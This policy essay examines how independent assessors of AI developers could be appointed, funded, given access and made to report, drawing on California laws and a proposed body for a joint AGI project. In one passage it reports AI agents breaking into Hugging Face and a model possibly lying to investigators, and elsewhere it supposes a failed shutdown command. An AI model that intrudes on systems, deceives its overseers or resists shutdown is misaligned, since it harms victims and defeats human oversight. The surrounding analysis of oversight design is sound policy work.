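The partners in a joint AGI project could agree in advance on who may inspect secret evidence by creating a standing body of assessors that all of them accept. Nobody has built such a body, but during 2026 legislators and AI companies began to arrange outside assessment of AI developers and faced many of the same choices. The founders of such a body would have to decide who picks and pays the assessors, what the assessors may see, how sure they must be, what deadlines they must meet, whether they publish their findings, and whether they also decide how to respond to them.

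### What existed by the end of November 2026

CAISI, AISI and METR already assess models from outside, and California has passed two laws to create a profession of AI auditors. SB 813 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. SB 813 does not oblige any developer to hire an auditor, and the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls its framework voluntary.

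Early versions of SB 813 gave developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily. If a certified model hurt someone, certification would have been a defence in court, and in a later draft it would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Either version would also have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so developers have less to gain from finding a lenient auditor, but also less reason to ask for an audit at all.

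The legislators created the auditors before requiring anyone to use them, with a registry and a set of criteria to answer objections from business groups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis from July, notes that several earlier California bills had proposed compulsory audits and none had become law with that requirement intact. Business groups had objected that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no agreed standards and nobody to discipline a bad auditor.

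The next step was the November recommendations of Newsom's expert panel. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes independent testing as mandatory at every stage of training, development and deployment, against standards that the state would set. The table shows how far each arrangement had progressed.

| Arrangement | Who has to take part | Status |
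|---|---|---|
| Tests by CAISI and AISI | Nobody, but they can test published weights without permission | In use |
| METR's tests and investigations | Developers that agree | In use |
| SB 813 verification organisations | Nobody | Law, with criteria due by January 2028 |
| AB 1405 registry | Auditors that register | Law |
| Yearly audits under Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of large models with revenue above $500 million | Passed by the legislature in spring 2026 |
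| Federal licensing of verifiers, with audits twice a year | Large frontier developers | Discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan |
| State licensing and assignment of auditors | Developers of advanced models in California | Recommendation |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Pledge |
| Assessors for a joint AGI project | All partners | Idea only |

### Who appoints and pays the assessors

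According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. This pressure can affect even an honest assessor, who must decide whether a borderline result deserves a warning while knowing that the laboratory will choose who assesses its next model.

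SB 813 lets the assessed company pay its assessor at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an assessor can still lose next year's contract. Suppose a developer pays an assessor $2 million a year and the assessor hopes for ten more years of work. If a harsh finding raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, it costs the assessor $4 million on average, even under a contract that follows the rule. Under AB 1405, as CalMatters summarises it, an auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during an audit or have an interest likely to impair its objectivity. The ban on job talks covers people only while they are taking part in the audit, so the company could still make a generous offer a month later.

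Newsom's panel suggested that California consider assigning auditors to evaluations itself. A favourable report would then not help an auditor get its next job, but state officials would gain some influence over the result. An official who wanted a model off the market could send it to the harshest auditor on the list. Choosing licensed auditors at random would remove most of that influence. Anthropic has proposed paying for evaluations with government money or pooled funding, so that auditors do not depend on any one developer. With a pool, each developer would pay a share whether or not it liked its auditor.

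Assessors also need expensive tools, and a company can supply those too. METR used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits to investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). It spent the credits on GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. A version of Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

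METR had little choice but to use an AI model, because a person reading one message a minute would need about 29 working weeks to get through 70,000 of them. Having a model from a different company read the same messages and comparing the two accounts could have been safer, but OpenAI had no reason to pay for this. Newsom's panel wants to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. If auditors could use that cloud, they would depend less on the companies they investigate.

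An agency that licenses assessors can also put pressure on them. SB 813 lists the failings the agency must consider when deciding whether to suspend a verification organisation, including false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. It also lists conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence, which is broad enough for a hostile official to use against an assessor whose findings were inconvenient. A suspended assessor should be able to appeal to a court, and its licence should stay valid until the court rules, unless the assessor has leaked secrets or endangered someone.

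Finding enough competent people is also difficult. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a seven-member commission set standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about fields as different as health care, finance and transport. The final law drops the commission and requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors know where one another's systems are likely to be weak, but they would all benefit from an easy test.

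### What assessors may see

Anthropic's proposal from June 2026 would give an evaluator the unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The Illinois bill goes further in principle, granting auditors all materials reasonably necessary for their work. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan adds access to personnel and records. In each case somebody has to decide what is relevant or necessary, and the developer knows what there is to ask for. An evaluator who starts from the developer's own risk report will tend to examine the risks the developer has thought of.

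Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, are meant to reduce this disadvantage. Amodei called for them in September, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI say they will commit to outside monitoring. California considered making it compulsory. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for embedded third parties to verify a company's safety framework and independently check its evaluations.

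Evaluators working inside an AI developer could watch a model during ordinary work and see how it was trained. METR says ordinary pre-release tests lack this kind of access. The evaluators could also learn things that no formal request would have uncovered, for example by hearing an engineer complain that a shutdown command had failed.

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, and a company that hosts them only under a voluntary pledge can move them to another building or end the arrangement. Evaluators may also know about trouble and still fail to act in time, as happened with American bank supervisors. Moving evaluators to another company every year or two would limit familiarity, but they would leave just as they learned how the systems work.

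Assessors need sources that the company they are assessing does not control. Governor Newsom's panel would extend California's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Under the European Union's code of practice, as Zhang and colleagues explain, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company's lawyers are less likely to hold back a report.

### How sure an assessor must be

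Even a good assessor will mostly raise false alarms if real emergencies are rare. Suppose an assessor examines 10,000 claimed emergencies, of which 200 (2%) are real. The assessor recognises 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. That produces 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so only about 27% of the alarms are correct.

Using several assessors helps if their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two of three recognise a real emergency is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³, or 97.2%. The chance that at least two wrongly flag a harmless claim is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The table compares four rules. Its last two columns show the results when the assessors sometimes rely on the same evidence or method and so all reach the same verdict, right or wrong.

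| Rule for raising an alarm | Real emergencies caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 9,800 | Alarms that are right | If they share a source in 10% of cases | If they share a source in half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 180 | 490 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Any one of three | 200 | 1,398 | 13% | 13% | 17% |
| Two of three | 194 | 71 | 73% | 63% | 40% |
| All three | 146 | 1 | 99% | 75% | 40% |

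Requiring two of three assessors to agree produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer real emergencies than relying on a single assessor. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false alarms but misses 27% of real emergencies. False alarms are then so rare that a small amount of shared error accounts for nearly all of them. If the assessors share a source in only a tenth of cases, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 99% to 75%. If they share one in every case, three assessors are no better than one.

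The number of assessors who must raise an alarm depends on what the alarm will trigger. When one of the three raises it, the claim has a 27% chance of being true, which is enough to stop a model if officials put their break-even probability at 10%. Partners who would give up their vetoes only if a claim is more likely true than not need two of the three to raise it. They also need assessors whose evidence is mostly separate, because if the three share a source in more than about 28% of cases, the chance that the claim is true falls below 50% even when two raise the alarm.

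Separate organisations are not necessarily independent in this sense. Three firms can make the same mistake if they run the same public benchmark with the same testing software, or ask the same AI model to read the logs. An assessment body should give its assessors different tests and tools, pay them from a common fund, and collect their verdicts before they talk to one another. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that experts who rate governments' readiness for AI crises state their reasons before giving a score, and that some of them rate the same cases so that organisers can see how far they agree. Assessors may agree because they share an error, but their written reasons would show whether they had relied on the same report.

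The 90% and 5% figures are invented, and nobody knows the real rates for AI because there have been so few emergencies. An assessment body could estimate them by mixing practice cases with real ones. It would need many practice cases, because an assessor that raised no false alarms in 60 harmless ones would have shown only that its false-alarm rate was probably below 5%.

### How fast assessors must report

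Most existing deadlines apply to developers. New York gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the European code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An assessor's work begins after the report and may take longer than planned. METR planned to spend two days on the Hugging Face investigation but spent six. The 72-hour deadline in the draft AEGIS Act would start only after such work ends.

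For a power to stop a model, the body could assess each claim in two stages. One assessor, on duty that week, would answer within 48 hours, and a yes would halt the model provisionally. Two others would then have two weeks to review the claim, and the halt would continue only if at least one of them agreed. With the same invented error rates, the first stage would wrongly halt 490 models in 10,000 claims, but the second would lift about 442 of those halts within the two weeks. Together, the two stages would catch 178 of the 200 real emergencies, and 79% of the halts that continued would be justified. A mistaken "no" from the duty assessor would end the matter, so a partner should be able to ask for a second opinion.

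Speed also depends on what assessors know before an alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government AGI project report on its models at regular intervals, at every set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. In 2025, OpenAI ran its evaluations after each doubling of effective compute, Anthropic after each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after each sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would have led to six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Results from six rounds would be much more useful than results from two or three to an assessor called in after 48 hours of crisis.

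### What assessors publish

Under SB 813, verification organisations will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on their methods, their funding and any change in their application details. They may black out trade secrets and material that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. These reports will help outsiders judge the assessors, but they need not reveal what an assessor found in any particular model.

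The Illinois bill gives the attorney general and the state's emergency agency access to the full audit and requires developers to publish a summary. Anthropic proposes that evaluators publish a review of the developer's risk report, including whether the redactions were justified and whether the evaluator disagreed about the overall level of risk. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish their concerns, including any about how the company had treated them. That would be a clear improvement on METR's position when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions.

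Publishing findings during an emergency can itself cause harm. A notice that assessors have found a new way around a model's safeguards encourages people to look for it, and customers may abandon a developer over an alarm that two other assessors are about to reject. But if the body decides case by case what to release, the developer will lobby it each time, so it would be better to set the rule beforehand. The body could announce the halt and its legal basis at once, publish the assessors' votes and reasons after 30 days, and withhold only the technical details that would help an attacker. It should also publish dissenting opinions, partly so that others can check later which assessors tend to be right.

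### Whether assessors also decide

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board qualified to assess AI risk the legal authority to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model or giving one wider permissions. A project racing a rival could easily ignore a board that could only advise. However, this power would expose assessors to pressure from everyone who wants a particular decision. It would also tempt them to do what WHO's committee did over Ebola in Congo, when it let the likely effects of declaring an emergency influence its judgment of whether there was one.

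The IAEA's inspectors find facts and leave decisions to governments, which keeps the two tasks separate but lets governments ignore the findings. California's recommendations are closer to that model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, licensed organisations would continually test models and send regulators unredacted findings, while state officials would decide whether to order a shutdown. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed. After each order, the state's emergency office would investigate what had happened, which would be the best chance to find out whether the assessors had been right.

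A third possibility is for legislators or partners to decide in advance what follows from a finding. Assessors would report only whether the evidence met the written condition and how confident they were. If it did, a temporary measure would follow automatically. This suits a stop because people can reverse it. If the decision is whether to speed up a project, the finding should only allow the partners to vote on it.

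### Assessors for a joint AGI project

No project has adopted rules like these, but the four governments could have agreed on them when they founded theirs, before one government claimed that a rival was close to a breakthrough.

| Question | Stopping a model | Suspending vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding needed | One assessor, then a second within two weeks | Two of three, at least one without the claimant's evidence |
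| Assessors cannot decide | The model stays off | The vetoes stay |
| A partner withholds evidence | The model stays off | The request fails |
| Expiry | When two weeks pass without a second assessor's agreement, or when the danger ends | 60 days, with renewal only on new evidence |

#### Evidence that one partner keeps secret

Each of the other three governments would nominate several candidates as assessors, and the partner that holds the intelligence would check their backgrounds long before any emergency. It could reject individuals, but would have to accept at least one from each government. If it later made a claim, the assessors would read the raw material in its offices and leave their notes there. They would tell the partners only the answers to fixed questions, such as how many separate sources support the claim, whether the material includes any evidence against it, and how likely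 they think it is to be true.

The partner would object that even this could expose a spy inside the rival's laboratory. It may be right, and if the claim were true, the rule would then cause the body to miss a real threat. But without the rule, the other three would have only the claimant's word.

Reading the file doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the claimant chose what went into it. Three assessors who read the same selective file are little better than one, whose alarm is right 27% of the time. At least one of the three should therefore work without the file, using chip sales, satellite images and tests of the rival's published models. If that assessor finds nothing to support the claim, the other two can still outvote them, so the rule should require a yes from someone who has not seen the file.

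A project could also prepare before anyone makes a claim. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a geopolitics division to track rivals' progress and plan for crises such as the theft of a model's weights. If such a unit reported to all the partners every quarter, the assessors could compare a claim with its earlier reports. A claimant who said in September that a rival was three months away would have to explain the change if the June report had put that rival two years behind, though there may be a good reason for it.

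#### A rival that refuses access

A rival's refusal to admit assessors is very weak evidence that it is close to a breakthrough, because a secretive state will likely refuse either way. If it would refuse 95% of the time when close and 80% of the time when not, a refusal would raise the probability of an imminent breakthrough from 2% to only 2.4%. Partners in a dispute may still take a refusal as a sign that the rival is hiding something, so the founding agreement should state that an outsider's refusal counts for nothing on its own.

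A member's refusal is different because the member has promised to admit the assessors and can hide its own dangerous model by breaking that promise. The agreement could treat the refusal as a finding that the model is dangerous and require the model to be halted until the assessors are let in.

#### Answering to all the partners

The body's independence depends mostly on its rules for appointments, removals and funding. If appointments need every partner's consent, any one partner can keep a post empty, as Russia and China did with the experts meant to monitor the sanctions on Iran. To prevent this, a sitting assessor could stay until the partners agree on a successor, or the body could fill the vacancy by lot from a list they had already approved. Partners could pay five years' budget in advance, so that none could withhold money after a report it disliked. Removing an assessor should require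 the agreement of three of the four governments, and the body should send each finding to all four at the same time.

#### Expiry and penalties

A suspension of the vetoes would lapse after 60 days. Renewal would need evidence that the assessors had not already considered, and the body would replace at least one assessor, because people who approved the first suspension would be reluctant to admit it was a mistake. Expiry cannot undo training, so the project should keep any model it trained during the suspension in storage that needs two partners' keys to open, until it has completed the reviews it skipped.

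Penalties for false claims would make the assessors' task easier by discouraging weak claims. If the threat of a penalty raised the share of real emergencies among claims from 2% to 10%, an alarm from two of three independent assessors would be correct 94% of the time instead of 73%. But penalizing every claim that proved wrong would also deter honest partners from speaking up. A government that thought its claim was 40% likely to be true would keep quiet, even though the others would surely want to hear it.

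Partners should therefore be penalised for inventing or withholding evidence, but not for mistakes. After each suspension, new assessors would compare what the partner had claimed with what it knew at the time. If a false claim were worth $3 billion to a partner and the assessors exposed one lie in three, the penalty would have to exceed $9 billion to make lying unprofitable, and a government is unlikely to pay a fine that large. Loss of access to the project's models would be easier to enforce, unless the offender hosts the data centres. To deter the host, the other partners would need to control something it could not quickly replace, such as the supply of new chips.
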